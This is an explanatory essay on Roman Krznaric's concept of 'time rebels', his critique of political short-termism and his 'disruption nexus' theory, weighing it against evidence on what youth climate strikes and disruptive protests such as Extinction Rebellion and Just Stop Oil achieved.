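# Roman Krznaric on "time rebels" and youth climate activism

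## Who are Krznaric's "time rebels", and what are they rebelling against?

Roman Krznaric (born 1971) is an Australian philosopher who taught politics and sociology in Essex, Cambridge and London, according to the short biography in Engadin Art Talks' *Roman Krznaric*, and now writes popular books about how ideas change societies. *The Good Ancestor* (2020), whose third part is titled "Bring on the Time Rebellion", argues for long-term thinking. Krznaric uses "time rebel" to mean anyone who works to extend society's time horizon and secure justice for future generations. Some of his examples come from the climate protests of 2018 and 2019. The term also covers lawyers, officials, town planners and artists, many of whom have never heard the term.

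### What the rebels are against

Krznaric opposes short-termism, the habit of giving too much weight to immediate gains and too little to later consequences. He lists six things that drive it in *Six ways to think long term*, an article for the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes long-term thinking. They include digital distraction, speculative finance and the pursuit of endless economic growth. The driver most relevant to protest is "political presentism", his term for the bias of democratic government towards the present and against future generations.

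Elections are the obvious cause of political short-termism, because a politician who faces voters in four years gains little from a policy whose benefits take forty years to arrive. In Resilience's *Four Ways to Redesign Democracy for Future Generations* (2020), Krznaric complains that politicians barely see past the next vote or the latest tweet. Special interests make the problem worse. He told Henderson in *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking* that corporations and other groups with near-term concerns can capture politics.

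The remaining cause is that people not yet born have no vote, no rights and, in most countries, no public body to represent them. Krznaric says he missed this during a decade as an academic political scientist. He compares the position of future generations with that of women and slaves before they had the vote. Borrowing from the systems theorist Donella Meadows, he also describes it as a failure of feedback, because politicians hear from the people their decisions hurt now but not from the people who will be alive in 2100.

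Thompson (2010) used the phrase "political presentism" in the subtitle of *Representing future generations*, ten years before Krznaric used it in *The Good Ancestor*, and traced the bias to four sources. First, people prefer the near to the distant, and a responsive government turns that preference into law. Second, democratic theory treats those who live under a law as its best judges, which favours those who can judge it today. Third, rulers hold office for a limited time and want results within it. Fourth, older voters are numerous enough to win policies such as US Social Security at the expense of the young.

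Corporate capture is not among the four, and voters themselves bear much of the blame. On Thompson's account, a democracy without lobbyists would still neglect the future. Krznaric does not deny that voters are impatient (he writes elsewhere of a "marshmallow brain" that seeks immediate rewards), but in his political writing it is the institutions that need to change.

Thompson also sees a virtue in presentism. Democracies are less willing than other governments to sacrifice living people for a distant goal, so they are less exposed to zealots and revolutionaries who ask for such sacrifices. Anyone who rebels in the name of the future needs an answer to this. Krznaric wants more democracy and rejects the idea that enlightened despots would plan better. He relies on the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, in which the scientist Jamie McQuilkin scores countries on environmental performance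 and on long-term investment in areas such as health and education. Democracies score clearly better than autocracies, with China and Singapore as exceptions, though Britain ranks only 45th of 122.

### Colonising the future

In his best-known metaphor, Krznaric compares the future to a colony. He argues that people in wealthy countries treat it as a distant outpost where they can dump ecological damage, nuclear waste and technological risk as if nobody lived there. He includes artificial intelligence among these risks, usually citing autonomous weapons as the example.

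The image comes from his own country's history. Britain took Australia in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries under a doctrine now called *terra nullius*, "nobody's land", although Indigenous people were living there. In *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, an interview for the FUTURES Podcast, Krznaric told Mason that we now live in an age of *tempus nullius*, "nobody's time". To show how many people this overlooks, he cites the writer Richard Fisher's calculation that about 100 billion people have lived and died in the past 50,000 years, 7.7 billion were alive at the time of writing, and some 6.75 trillion will be born in the next 50,000 years if this century's birth rate holds. That condition is very uncertain, but the argument hardly needs it, since Krznaric puts the number for the next two centuries alone at tens of billions.

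He finds the same attitude in discounting, the economists' practice of counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At a rate of 3.5 per cent a year, £100 of benefit counts as about £18 today if it arrives in fifty years, and about £3 if it arrives in a century. Krznaric told Mason that governments basically ignore benefits more than fifty years off. At a 3.5 per cent rate, this is an exaggeration for benefits just over fifty years away, but it is nearly true for those two hundred years away.

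The colonial comparison fails in one respect. Indigenous Australians could and did resist, but the people of 2150 do not exist yet and cannot. Krznaric builds on this difference, saying that the unborn cannot throw themselves in front of the king's horse like a suffragette or go on a Salt March like Gandhi. Only people alive now can resist on their behalf, and the time rebels take on that role.

Krznaric pays less attention to a second difficulty. In discussing theories of justice that rest on agreement, Thompson points out that the principles a society adopts now help determine who will exist later. The victims of *tempus nullius* have no identity yet, unlike the colonised, who were particular people with particular land. That does not excuse poisoning the air they will breathe, but it makes it odd to describe action on their behalf as a liberation struggle.

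### Strikes, blockades and borrowed votes

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then fifteen, began sitting outside the Swedish parliament during school hours. She wanted Sweden to cut its emissions in line with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Within months students across Europe were striking on Fridays under the name Fridays for Future. Clean Energy Wire reported that organisers from several countries met in Berlin in March 2019 and turned the movement's attention to that spring's European elections.

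Extinction Rebellion, a mainly adult movement that uses civil disobedience, started in Britain in the same year as Thunberg's strike. It demanded that the government tell the truth about the climate and ecological emergency, cut net emissions to zero by 2025, and set up a citizens' assembly (randomly selected citizens who study a question and make recommendations) and follow its decisions. In April 2019 its supporters blocked five sites in London. One activist who helped to take Waterloo Bridge told New Left Review that they held it for two weeks and that many who turned up had never protested before. The same activist said that a UN scientific report on 1.5°C of warming had set off both Extinction Rebellion and Thunberg, but the report came out in October 2018, two months after her first strike.

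Krznaric applies his diagnosis to the school strikes. A fifteen-year-old will live with the climate of 2080 but has no vote on it, so protest is the option left. In the Resilience essay, he asks why angry teenage strikers should have to rely on adult proxies when they could have a say themselves. After the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow, he told the Dutch university paper Univers that youth activists belonged in the negotiations but had been stuck outside (*Public philosopher Roman Krznaric*, 2021).

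Politicians' own words sometimes illustrate Krznaric's point. In February 2019, when young activists asked the Californian senator Dianne Feinstein to back the Green New Deal, she told one of them, "Well, you didn't vote for me." *Too Young to Vote?* (First-Arai, 2019) recounts this exchange and describes a European campaign that tried to get round children's lack of a vote. Mark Woerde, founder of the Dutch organisation Letsheal.org, worked with Lilly Platt, an eleven-year-old school striker in the Netherlands, to have children ask adults for their votes in the May 2019 European elections. Lilly's grandfather Jim agreed to give up his, and he and Lilly made a video that went viral with hashtags including #givethekidsyourvote.

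The Brexit referendum had persuaded Jim Platt, 79, that old people were voting on consequences they would not live to see. *Climate-conscious voters entrust E.U. ballots to their grandchildren* (Givetash, 2019) describes the video in which he says, "It will be me writing it but it will be your hand guiding it". Australian parents borrowed the hashtag for their federal election that month. In Scotland, thirteen-year-old Holly Gillibrand persuaded a relative to vote for the candidate with the most active climate promises. *Greta Thunberg urges EU voters to back child climate activists* (The Local, 2019) reported that Thunberg, also too young to vote, asked adults to vote on behalf of people like her.

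Green parties gained 24 seats in the election. The political scientist Jan Rovny, whom First-Arai interviewed, attributed this to national circumstances, higher turnout and a general rise in concern about the climate. Nobody seems to have counted how many votes children directed, and there is no reason to think those votes changed who won any seat.

Krznaric tells the story in his 2020 TED talk, which Amara's *How to be a good ancestor* transcribes. He describes teenagers across Europe lobbying their parents and grandparents, which leaves out the adult campaigner and makes Lilly Platt a little older than she was. He and his partner then did this themselves for the next British general election, debating the party manifestos with their eleven-year-old twins and letting each child decide where to put the cross. He adds that the twins did not simply copy their parents' politics.

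The borrowed vote is a charming experiment that helps children, but it may not help future generations. Thompson separates two forms of presentism, the neglect of people too young to be citizens and the neglect of people not yet born, and a borrowed vote directly addresses only the first. Lowie van Liere, a 75-year-old Dutch grandfather in Givetash's report, came closer to addressing the second. His grandson was too young to have opinions, so van Liere planned to vote with the boy in mind. An adult voting on behalf of the unborn can do no more than this, and must still rely on their own judgement.

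### Who gets the name

Krznaric's time rebels include Greta Thunberg and Extinction Rebellion. Jones (2020), in *Book Review*, cites both as the book's high-profile examples and adds that Krznaric tells many more stories about people working on political and economic systems. Workman, the American publisher, gives Thunberg more prominence, stating in its blurb for *The Good Ancestor* that Krznaric aims to inspire more time rebels "like Greta Thunberg".

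His shorter pieces emphasise different rebels. The Resilience essay describes a vanguard of activists, policymakers and academics, and singles out Sophie Howe, then the Welsh commissioner for future generations. Krznaric (2020), in *Does Democracy Need a Time Rebellion?*, written for the British participation charity Involve, also names the Welsh commissioner, along with Our Children's Trust, a law firm that sues American governments on behalf of young people, and Future Design, a Japanese movement in which residents plan their towns while imagining that they live in 2060. Neither that piece nor the TED talk names Thunberg or Extinction Rebellion, and the talk does not mention the school strikes. The young rebels in the talk bring lawsuits or borrow votes. It also features an Arctic seed vault and Katie Paterson, a Scottish artist whose Future Library collects manuscripts that no one may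 read until 2114.

The widest list of time rebels comes from the FUTURES Podcast, where Mason brought up Thunberg as an example. Krznaric took up the example, noting that Thunberg has called for "cathedral thinking" (starting projects that outlast their founders), and added his own children, who had been protesting about the climate. He also included Black Lives Matter, because its supporters refuse to pass the injustices of slavery on to another generation. He called it as much a time rebel movement as transhumanism, the project of remaking humans through technology.

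That last comparison is awkward for Krznaric, who distrusts transhumanism and thinks humanity's goal should be to live within the means of one planet. If a long view is enough to make someone a time rebel, the category includes people who want incompatible futures, and he concedes in the Long Now Foundation article that dictators and investment bankers can think long-term too. So the definition has to depend on the demand for justice, but then some of the cultural projects look out of place. The foundation's 10,000-year clock inside a Texan mountain is worth building, but it is hard to say who would be treated more justly because of it. The clock's main funder is Jeff Bezos of Amazon, and Krznaric himself sees a tension in taking money for it from the man behind the "Buy Now" button.

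Extinction Rebellion raises the opposite problem, because its deadline was much shorter than the hundred years Krznaric sets as the minimum for long-term thinking. It wanted net zero within about seven years, and one of its spokespeople, Read (2020), calls it "an emergency response" in *Extinction Rebellion*. Hayes and MacGregor, in *Taking Political Time*, think this emphasis on emergency got people to act, but only a socially narrow group, because it left too little time to build an inclusive movement. They also object to its appeals to people's worry for their own children and grandchildren, which can turn into protecting privilege and family assets.

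Krznaric has a fair reply to the first point. He told Mason that the need for long-term thinking is itself urgent, and it is consistent to hurry to prevent damage that will last for centuries. The second point is a stronger objection to his view, because he makes the same appeal. He told Univers that he pictures his daughter at ninety, sees that her life will depend on other people and on the natural world, and concludes that to care about her future he must care about all future life. But a wealthy parent could accept the premises without the conclusion and protect only their own child, for example by buying a house on higher ground.

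### A movement or a label

"They do not know they are time rebels", Krznaric said in the same interview, nor do they know that they are part of an emerging global movement. In the TED talk he calls the movement fragmented and still unnamed, but says it may become one of the most powerful political movements of the century. Speaking to Mason, he compared its significance with that of the movements behind the French Revolution.

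The school strikers knew they belonged to a movement, with a name, a weekly date and organisers who met across borders, and so did members of Extinction Rebellion. Krznaric groups them with a Welsh official, a Japanese economist and a Scottish artist as "time rebels", which in 2020 was a label rather than a movement they had knowingly joined. A few of the people he groups together have at least welcomed the label. Howe, Read and Paterson all supplied praise for *The Good Ancestor* for Krznaric's web page, and Paterson's contribution invites readers to "join the time rebellion", though endorsing a book is not the same as joining an organisation.

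Krznaric wants to unite the time rebels because he thinks they are already doing the same work, moving people from thinking in seconds and hours to thinking in decades and centuries, without recognising it in one another. He would like to put them all in one room and tell them so. He said this to Mason in 2020 and again in Tilburg in November 2021, when he called himself only an "aspiring" time rebel. His own acts of rebellion so far were joining Extinction Rebellion's protests in London and taking his children for a picnic in a 900-year-old tree.

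## How does he think the movement can end short-term politics?

Krznaric wants living people to act for the unborn, who cannot protest. He thinks this requires changing political institutions. In the Resilience essay he calls the hope that electing better politicians would be enough "wishful thinking", because far-sighted ministers would face much the same pressures from representative democracy as careless ones. To change the institutions, time rebels need ideas that make the present arrangements look indefensible, and enough pressure to make politicians act on those ideas.

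He calls the intended result "deep democracy". Activists, officials and academics have suggested more than seventy ways to build long-term thinking into government, and he groups the most promising into four proposals. Guardians of the future are officials or committees with a duty to represent children and the unborn. Citizens' assemblies are made up of people who don't have to win elections, and he would like one to replace the House of Lords. Intergenerational rights put protections for future people into law, ideally into constitutions, where governments cannot easily remove them. The fourth proposal is to move power from national governments to cities and regions. He again cites the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, on which decentralised countries such as Switzerland and Japan do well, though their wealth may explain their scores equally well.

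The politicians who would have to enact the programme are the ones it is supposed to restrain, and a parliament focused on the next election has little reason to give power to people chosen by lottery. In *How to be a Good Ancestor*, a review for Oxfam's development blog, Duncan Green (2020) asked who the "we" in Krznaric's proposals was and how these people would take power. Green also complained that Krznaric identifies democracies with good long-term records but does not investigate how they got them. The Guardian's reviewer similarly found Krznaric's remedies remote from existing politics.

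Green's question was especially awkward for Krznaric, who had surveyed theories of social change for Oxfam in *How Change Happens* (2007). He had drawn on fields from history to psychology and criticised development thinkers for using so few of them. Green credits that work with getting him to think about change as a subject in its own right.

### From ideas to disruption

In 2020 Krznaric's main answer was that ideas change first. He told Mason that new institutions can be built on top of new stories. He told Henderson that he wrote *The Good Ancestor* because he saw a "conceptual emergency", in which plenty of people called for long-term thinking but hardly anyone had worked out what it was. He borrowed the idea of leverage points from Donella Meadows, meaning the places in a system where a push has most effect. Taxes and regulations are weak leverage points, and the strongest is the paradigm,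 the assumptions that people no longer notice they hold. He wanted to replace two of these assumptions, that economies must always grow and that humans are short-term thinkers by nature.

Protest was already part of Krznaric's thinking. He wrote of a "time rebellion" in the book and spoke to Henderson of an "intergenerational liberation struggle". He had also protested himself. In *History for Tomorrow* (2024), he describes a day in the winter of 2018 when Extinction Rebellion supporters dug a hole in the lawn of Parliament Square to bury a coffin marked "Our Future", then sat down in the traffic. He admits he would rather have been in a library, but the ordinary climate marches he had been on seemed to have changed very little.

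By 2024 Krznaric was emphasising disruptive protest. The first chapter of *History for Tomorrow* is subtitled "Rebel Movements and the Power of Disobedience". In *Lessons From History for a Better Future*, a talk at a TED climate event, Krznaric (2024) defended Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil as heirs of the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement. A few months later he told Fontes (2025), in *Movimentos disruptivos como resposta à crise climática*, that disruptive movements are "absolutely fundamental" to getting a crisis onto the political agenda, although they still need moderate allies to lobby politicians. He had been urging philanthropists to fund disruptive groups and had sent his book to Roger Hallam, the Extinction Rebellion co-founder who had received a record sentence for promoting non-violent protest. The phrase "time rebel" appears in neither the talk nor the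 interview.

He still pursues the older theme. At the DLD conference in Munich he spoke about being a good ancestor in 2025 and about social innovation in 2026, arguing, according to DLD's summary, that history is a greater untapped resource than technology. The Spanish edition of *History for Tomorrow* also came out in 2026 (Palomeque, 2026, *Mirar al pasado puede ayudar a orientarnos en este presente turbulento*). On a visit to Barcelona he was still asking whether past revolts offer a way through present troubles (Martínez Alarcón, 2026, *Existe un deseo de regresar a un pasado mítico o idealizado*).

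### The disruption nexus

Krznaric used to think that enough climate disasters in a short time would make governments act. He imagined hurricanes hitting Shanghai and New York in the same week that the Thames flooded London. In *The disruption nexus*, an essay for the magazine Aeon based on his 2024 book, he explains why he gave up this idea. Governments have too many reasons not to act, including the fossil fuel lobby and their fear of abandoning growth. So he looked for times when governments had made rapid and radical changes, and found four kinds: war, disaster, revolution and disruption.

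During the Second World War, the United States banned the manufacture of private cars and raised its top rate of income tax to 94 per cent. After the floods of 1953 killed almost 2,000 people, the Dutch began building sea defences that cost the equivalent of a fifth of a year's GDP. Revolutionary governments in China and Cuba redistributed land and taught hundreds of thousands of adults to read.

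Climate change is the "wrong kind of crisis" for all of these. It has no foreign enemy, and it has not followed a revolution. The Dutch case looks closest, but the government there acted only after people had drowned, even though engineers had warned of flooding for years and plans for the defences already existed. If governments wait for a climate catastrophe before they act, it may be impossible to reverse.

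Krznaric thinks the movement can do this through disruption, which he explains with a triangle he calls the "disruption nexus". Its corners are a crisis (usually milder than a war or a revolution), a disruptive social movement and a set of visionary ideas. The movement amplifies the crisis until officials who had learned to live with it must deal with it. The crisis makes new ideas relevant, because the old ones have visibly stopped working. The new ideas in turn inspire the movement and give it something to ask for. A crisis by itself seldom changes much, since the people in charge can usually patch up the old system.

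His other examples include Finland, where a general strike against Russian rule in 1905 gave campaigners for women's suffrage an opportunity. The League of Working Women held more than 200 protests, and women won the vote in 1906. He also cites the fall of the Berlin Wall, which he discussed with Chang in the radio interview *How big crisis has to be to provoke radical social change*. The East German leadership was in chaos, ideas of free elections and free movement were circulating, and 100,000 people were on the streets of Leipzig.

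### Jamaica and Captain Swing

He writes most about the abolition of slavery in the British colonies. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, but more than 700,000 people remained enslaved on its Caribbean sugar plantations. The planters' lobby, known as the West India Interest, spent £20,000 a year on pro-slavery publicity from 1823. Its cleverest argument was for delay, and one 1824 article suggested 1860 as the earliest date when enslaved people could be freed without harm. The main abolitionist society accepted much of this argument and had the word "Gradually" in its name, while radicals such as Elizabeth Heyrick wanted immediate freedom. Krznaric sees the same gradualism in Shell's plans to reach net zero by 2050.

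Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Jamaica, planned a sit-down strike for wages after Christmas 1831 and also organised militias. On 27 December, rebels set fire to a plantation on a ridge as a signal. More than 20,000 people joined the revolt and burned over 200 plantations before troops regained control at the end of January. The fighting killed more than 200 rebels and 14 whites. Courts then tried 626 rebels and sentenced 312 to death, including Sharpe.

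The reprisals horrified the British public, and the revolt frightened the government. Lord Howick, a junior minister for the colonies, told the governor of Jamaica that "emancipation alone will effectually avert the danger". Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. It gave the owners compensation worth 40 per cent of annual government spending and forced the people it freed to work unpaid for at least four more years.

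Parliament had the votes to do this partly because of a second rising. From August 1830, farm labourers in southern England smashed threshing machines and burned farm buildings, signing their threats with the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. Historians Krznaric quotes think the reforming Whigs would not have won their majority in 1831 without this violence. The Whigs then passed the Reform Act of 1832, which abolished many of the seats held by pro-slavery Tories.

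Krznaric grants that abolition had several causes, including sugar's declining importance to the British economy, but he makes a good case that the timing depended on revolt. He briefly mentions earlier risings in Barbados and Demerara, which did not end slavery. They are some of his best evidence, because they suggest that a revolt achieved more when Britain itself was in turmoil.

The story fits less well with the aim of ending short-term politics. Howick and his colleagues feared losing Jamaica, possibly within months, and did not need to think about the people of 1900. Disruption worked by turning a distant moral question into an immediate political danger. It exploited politicians' short-termism without ending it, so even a successful time rebellion would need deep democracy afterwards.

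### Occupy and the missing ideas

Krznaric cites the financial crash of 2008 as an example of failure. He argues that there was a crisis and a movement, Occupy, whose supporters camped in city centres and whose slogans included "Occupy Everything, Demand Nothing". But the movement had no new economic model to replace the old one, so governments bailed out the banks and the financial system survived. He thinks this would be less likely now that more people have heard of degrowth, modern monetary theory and "doughnut economics", which his partner, Kate Raworth, developed.

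The timing of Occupy is a problem for his argument. It began in 2011, about three years after the main bank bailouts, so when governments were deciding how to respond to the financial crisis, the triangle lacked a movement and perhaps ideas as well.

In *Movements Prepare for the Crisis. Money Prepares for the Response*, Kasper Benjamin also disputes that the ideas were missing. The anthropologist David Graeber, one of Occupy's leading voices, had just published a history of debt and wanted governments to cancel debts that people could not pay. Others at the time had plans for public banks and for taxes on financial transactions. Benjamin argues that Occupy lost because the finance industry had got to the Treasury first. Krznaric could reply that he meant ideas with a wide following. That distinction is reasonable, but under it an idea counts as present only once it has begun to succeed.

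### The climate protests of 2018 and 2019

Krznaric told Chang in general terms how climate change fits the triangle, with droughts and hurricanes as the crisis, the rights of future generations among the ideas, and movements that need to grow. He did not apply the triangle to the school strikes and Extinction Rebellion's first year, so what follows is an inference from his model.

The school strikes and Extinction Rebellion's London blockades of April 2019 easily qualify as the movement corner. The New York Review of Books recounted that activists parked a pink boat marked "TELL THE TRUTH" at a busy junction, and that police arrested more than a thousand people.

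The crisis corner is harder to fill, because although the climate was in trouble, Britain's political crisis that spring was Brexit. In her speech in Strasbourg that April, Thunberg complained that European leaders had held three emergency summits on Brexit and none on the climate. A crisis over something else can help a movement, as unrest over wages and the franchise helped the abolitionists in 1831, but Brexit seems mostly to have drawn attention away from the climate. The protesters had to create the sense of emergency themselves, and to some extent they did. Hayes and MacGregor credit the London protests with prompting a wave of climate emergency declarations by local councils.

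Ideas such as the Green New Deal and Raworth's doughnut were available, but Extinction Rebellion did not campaign for a particular economic programme. It wanted a citizens' assembly to choose the route to net zero. Thunberg asked politicians to "unite behind the science", but science cannot settle who should pay for cutting emissions, although it can show how fast they must fall. There is a democratic case for leaving such choices to the public. Judged by the disruption nexus, though, the protests had a strong movement, a crisis partly of their own making and demands that lacked detail, so Krznaric should not have expected them to bring about a transformation.

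The next crisis was the pandemic, and in July 2020 Krznaric wrote that reformers should use it to rethink democracy. He already had plenty of ideas to offer, but school closures made it hard to hold school strikes.

### Could the model be wrong?

Krznaric acknowledges that he picks his cases for the inspiration they offer. In the introduction to *History for Tomorrow*, he answers the charge of cherry-picking by saying that "cherries are for picking". That is reasonable in a book meant to encourage campaigners, but it is a poor basis for a general claim about when change happens, because a collection of successes cannot show how often the same ingredients failed to produce change. He also denies in the introduction that he is advocating any theoretical model of historical change, yet the diagram of the disruption nexus in his Aeon essay is credited to the same book.

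The corners of the triangle are also rather loosely defined. In the Aeon essay the Captain Swing riots are part of the crisis that surrounded abolition, but in the book they are an example of a disruptive movement. If one event can count as either, a historian who knows the outcome can nearly always find all three elements in a success and a missing one in a failure. A fairer test would list crises in advance, record which had movements and developed ideas at the time, and only then look at the results. Krznaric has not tried this, but he claims only that change is most likely when all three elements are present.

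He also concedes in the essay that power may be too entrenched, as when American peace activists turned much of the public against the Vietnam War but could not stop it. He acknowledges that individual leaders matter, naming Sharpe and Heyrick, and that responses to different crises can conflict. When France tried to raise fuel taxes in 2018 to cut emissions, the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) rebelled over the cost of living, using disruption to defend their immediate household budgets.

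His last and most serious caveat is that crises can also help the far right. The Depression of the 1930s helped create Scandinavia's welfare states, but it also helped fascism in Germany and Italy. He told Chang that far-right movements are now making use of high food and energy prices, and that progressives need organisation and ideas ready before the next crisis.

Krznaric treats entrenched power as a caveat, but Kasper Benjamin thinks it decided every example the model rests on. Hungary in 1956 and Prague in 1968 had crises, movements and ideas, but Soviet tanks crushed both movements. In 1989 Gorbachev did not send in the tanks. On 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor of Germany, the Danish prime minister struck a deal with the farmers' party that became a foundation of the welfare state. Germany also had many movements and reform programmes. Kasper Benjamin attributes the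 difference to the organised power that Danish workers and farmers had built over decades through unions, cooperatives and parties.

Relative power explains the failures better than a missing corner does, but this explanation can also become circular if the only sign that a side was stronger is that it won. To avoid that, power has to be measured beforehand, for instance by counting union members or seats in parliament. The explanation is uncomfortable for the time rebels because schoolchildren can't vote or withhold paid labour, and people not yet born have no power at all.

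### Panic and cathedrals

Building that kind of power takes what Hayes and MacGregor call "political time", and they think Extinction Rebellion's emergency framing left too little of it. They studied the 2019 protests and found a highly educated, middle-class movement in which the people risking arrest were overwhelmingly white. Defendants said in court that the state had broken its contract with citizens and that they were keeping one with their own children. Hayes and MacGregor prefer the campaign for a feminist Green New Deal, which starts from present inequalities. They found no mention of children or grandchildren in two of the campaign's main documents.

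The criticism matters to Krznaric because his model needs large movements. He told Chang that the Vietnam protests had not been big enough. But Hayes and MacGregor concede that the feminist campaign is less well known than Extinction Rebellion, and they do not show that patient coalition-building would cut emissions in time. They also warn that talk of catastrophe can turn into fatalism. Krznaric agrees, and told Mason that he rejects the belief of some in Extinction Rebellion that collapse is inevitable.

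Thunberg's speech in Strasbourg, given the day after the fire at Notre-Dame, tried to combine urgency with a long view. She told her audience "I want you to panic" and called for emissions to be at least halved by 2030, less than eleven years away. She ended by asking for "cathedral thinking", by which she meant laying foundations before anyone knows how to build the ceiling. Krznaric uses the phrase a little differently, but the two meanings are compatible, since a power grid begun in a hurry may serve people for a century. Thunberg used it to answer politicians who want a complete plan before they start.

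Krznaric told Mason that the urgency is "paradoxical" because campaigners must also "play the long game". He said that struggles for human rights have always taken at least half a century. British women formed their first suffrage organisation in 1867 and waited more than fifty years for the vote. In *History for Tomorrow* he returns to the suffrage campaign but concentrates on its militant phase after 1903, when Emmeline Pankhurst's followers broke windows and burned post boxes.

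Both accounts can be true. Campaigners spent decades spreading the case against slavery, and Parliament abolished it less than two years after the Jamaica revolt. The disruption nexus may describe the end of a long campaign, after the slow work of persuasion is done.

Climate change leaves little time for slow political reform. Krznaric calculates that keeping warming below 1.5°C would have required global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 8 to 10 per cent a year for at least a decade from 2024, a total cut of roughly 57 to 65 per cent over ten years. In 2020, with much of the world in lockdown, they fell by 6.4 per cent. If deep democracy takes half a century to win, today's kind of government will have to make those cuts, yet Krznaric wants deep democracy because he doubts that this kind of government can. Until deep democracy arrives, his plan depends on protesters making politicians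 more afraid of inaction than of action.

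## What have school strikes and disruptive protest achieved?

Climate protest might make the public more worried, shift votes, change policy, or get governments to plan further ahead. Krznaric promises longer-term planning, but researchers have mostly studied the other effects. *The Impacts of Climate Activism* (Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies and found strong evidence that activism moves public opinion and media coverage in favour of climate action. It found moderate evidence that activism affects votes and what politicians talk about, and only suggestive evidence that it affects policy or emissions. Very few of the studies checked whether the effects last, according to a summary of the review by the Commons Library, a website for activists.

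### Public concern

Extinction Rebellion blockaded parts of London in April 2019. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) is based on a poll of the same adults before, during and after the blockades. The share who had heard of the group rose from 9 to 50 per cent. Environmental concern rose by 0.16 of a standard deviation, a small effect that had not faded a few weeks later. Average support for disruption did not change significantly, but people's views of it moved further apart.

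It is hard to be sure the blockades caused the rise in concern. People who learned of Extinction Rebellion during the blockades did not become more concerned than people who still hadn't heard of it. Kenward and Brick also ran an experiment in which 1,441 people saw a BBC report on the protest, a Daily Mail article about it, a video made by the activists or an unrelated clip about Shakespeare's house. None of the three items about the protest changed environmental concern. Other things were happening that spring too, and Read (2021), in *What next on climate*, gives a David Attenborough documentary some of the credit for the change in opinion, alongside Extinction Rebellion and the school strikers. The poll also has weaknesses, since it lost nearly half its 832 participants by the last round and Extinction Rebellion, of which Kenward was a member, commissioned it.

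The German evidence is stronger. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, used 24,535 responses from 2016 to 2020 to a large household survey conducted year-round. They compared people who happened to be interviewed just before a widely reported protest with people interviewed just after. The share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher in the two weeks after a protest. School strikes raised it by about 1.0 point and civil disobedience by about 1.6, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Concern did not fall significantly in any group they examined, including people on the right.

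A rise of 1.2 points is respectable in a country where 81 per cent of people were already concerned in 2015. But the effect shrank as concern grew and fewer people were left to persuade. Most of the civil disobedience took place at coal mines and similar sites, where it delayed fewer commuters than a blocked road in London would, so the result does not show that stopping traffic is harmless.

### Votes

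In *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024) tested whether the school strikes helped the German Greens. They combined records of nearly 4,000 protests in 2019 with mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each county took part. They then compared participation with the change in the Green vote, using 960 county results from European, state and federal elections between 2019 and 2021.

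Where participation was one standard deviation higher, the Greens gained an extra 0.76 percentage points, about a twentieth of their average 15.4 per cent share at the previous elections. Greener counties may produce both more strikers and more Green voters, so Fabel and colleagues looked at changes in the vote and also used rainfall to predict participation. Rain on 15 March 2019, the first global strike day, kept some people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. With this method, they estimated a gain of 0.43 points, with a margin of error that only just excludes zero. A more standard version of the calculation gave a larger but statistically insignificant result. The link between strikes and Green votes is therefore well established, but the evidence that the strikes caused the votes is weaker.

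Even if the protests helped the Greens, they account for only a little of the party's success. Clean Energy Wire reported that the researchers traced about 7 per cent of the party's gains to the protests.

In a separate survey of more than 76,000 people, those living with children under 18 were more likely to intend to switch to the Greens where local participation was higher. There was no significant link among everyone else. The 2019 campaign for borrowed votes had asked adults to vote as children wished, and many German parents seem to have moved in that direction without making pledges.

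This is encouraging for children who want political influence, but less so for Krznaric. The simplest explanation is that parents listened to their own children, or worried about them. If the strikes had persuaded voters to take future generations seriously, some voters without children should have switched too, because they have as much reason as parents to care about the people of 2150.

### Policy

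According to *Free-Riding for Future* (2021), there was still "no solid evidence" that climate protest had changed climate policy, although researchers had shown that other protests could change policy. The American Tea Party rallies of 2009, for example, made members of Congress vote more conservatively.

Read argues that Extinction Rebellion had already won concessions in Britain. Within months of the April 2019 blockades, Theresa May's government legislated for net zero emissions by 2050, and parliamentary committees set up a citizens' assembly on climate change. Read, who had arranged a meeting between the activists and the environment secretary, thinks it very unlikely that May would have passed the law without the activists. That is doubtful, because in October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion's public launch, the government had asked its official climate advisers to consider a net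 zero date. Read is more convincing about the assembly, because hardly anyone else in British politics was asking for one. But the assembly had no power to make decisions, and the protesters had wanted net zero by 2025.

A later group, Insulate Britain, blocked motorways in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. Mentions of insulation in Parliament and the press rose sharply, and the government later introduced an insulation scheme. The Commons Library cites an estimate of a 10 per cent chance that the protests brought the scheme forward by about a year, which amounts to an expected gain of about five weeks.

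*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) is the best recent study of a single campaign. Just Stop Oil began in 2022, demanding that Britain stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Its supporters threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and interrupted Wimbledon. British newspapers printed 106 articles mentioning oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August, after a summer of protests and a political row over the issue.

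In a small survey that July, 83 per cent of respondents had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 out of 250 could describe its demand accurately. Public opinion turned against a ban on new licences during the summer, mostly among Conservative voters, but support had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the Conservative government's arguments about energy security explain the dip better than the protests do. The Labour government that followed adopted the ban, but Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position without the campaign.

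### Does disruption put people off?

Only 16 per cent of the British public viewed Just Stop Oil favourably. Many critics of disruptive protest argue that this dislike spreads to the climate cause, and some experiments support them. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French people, who learned about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

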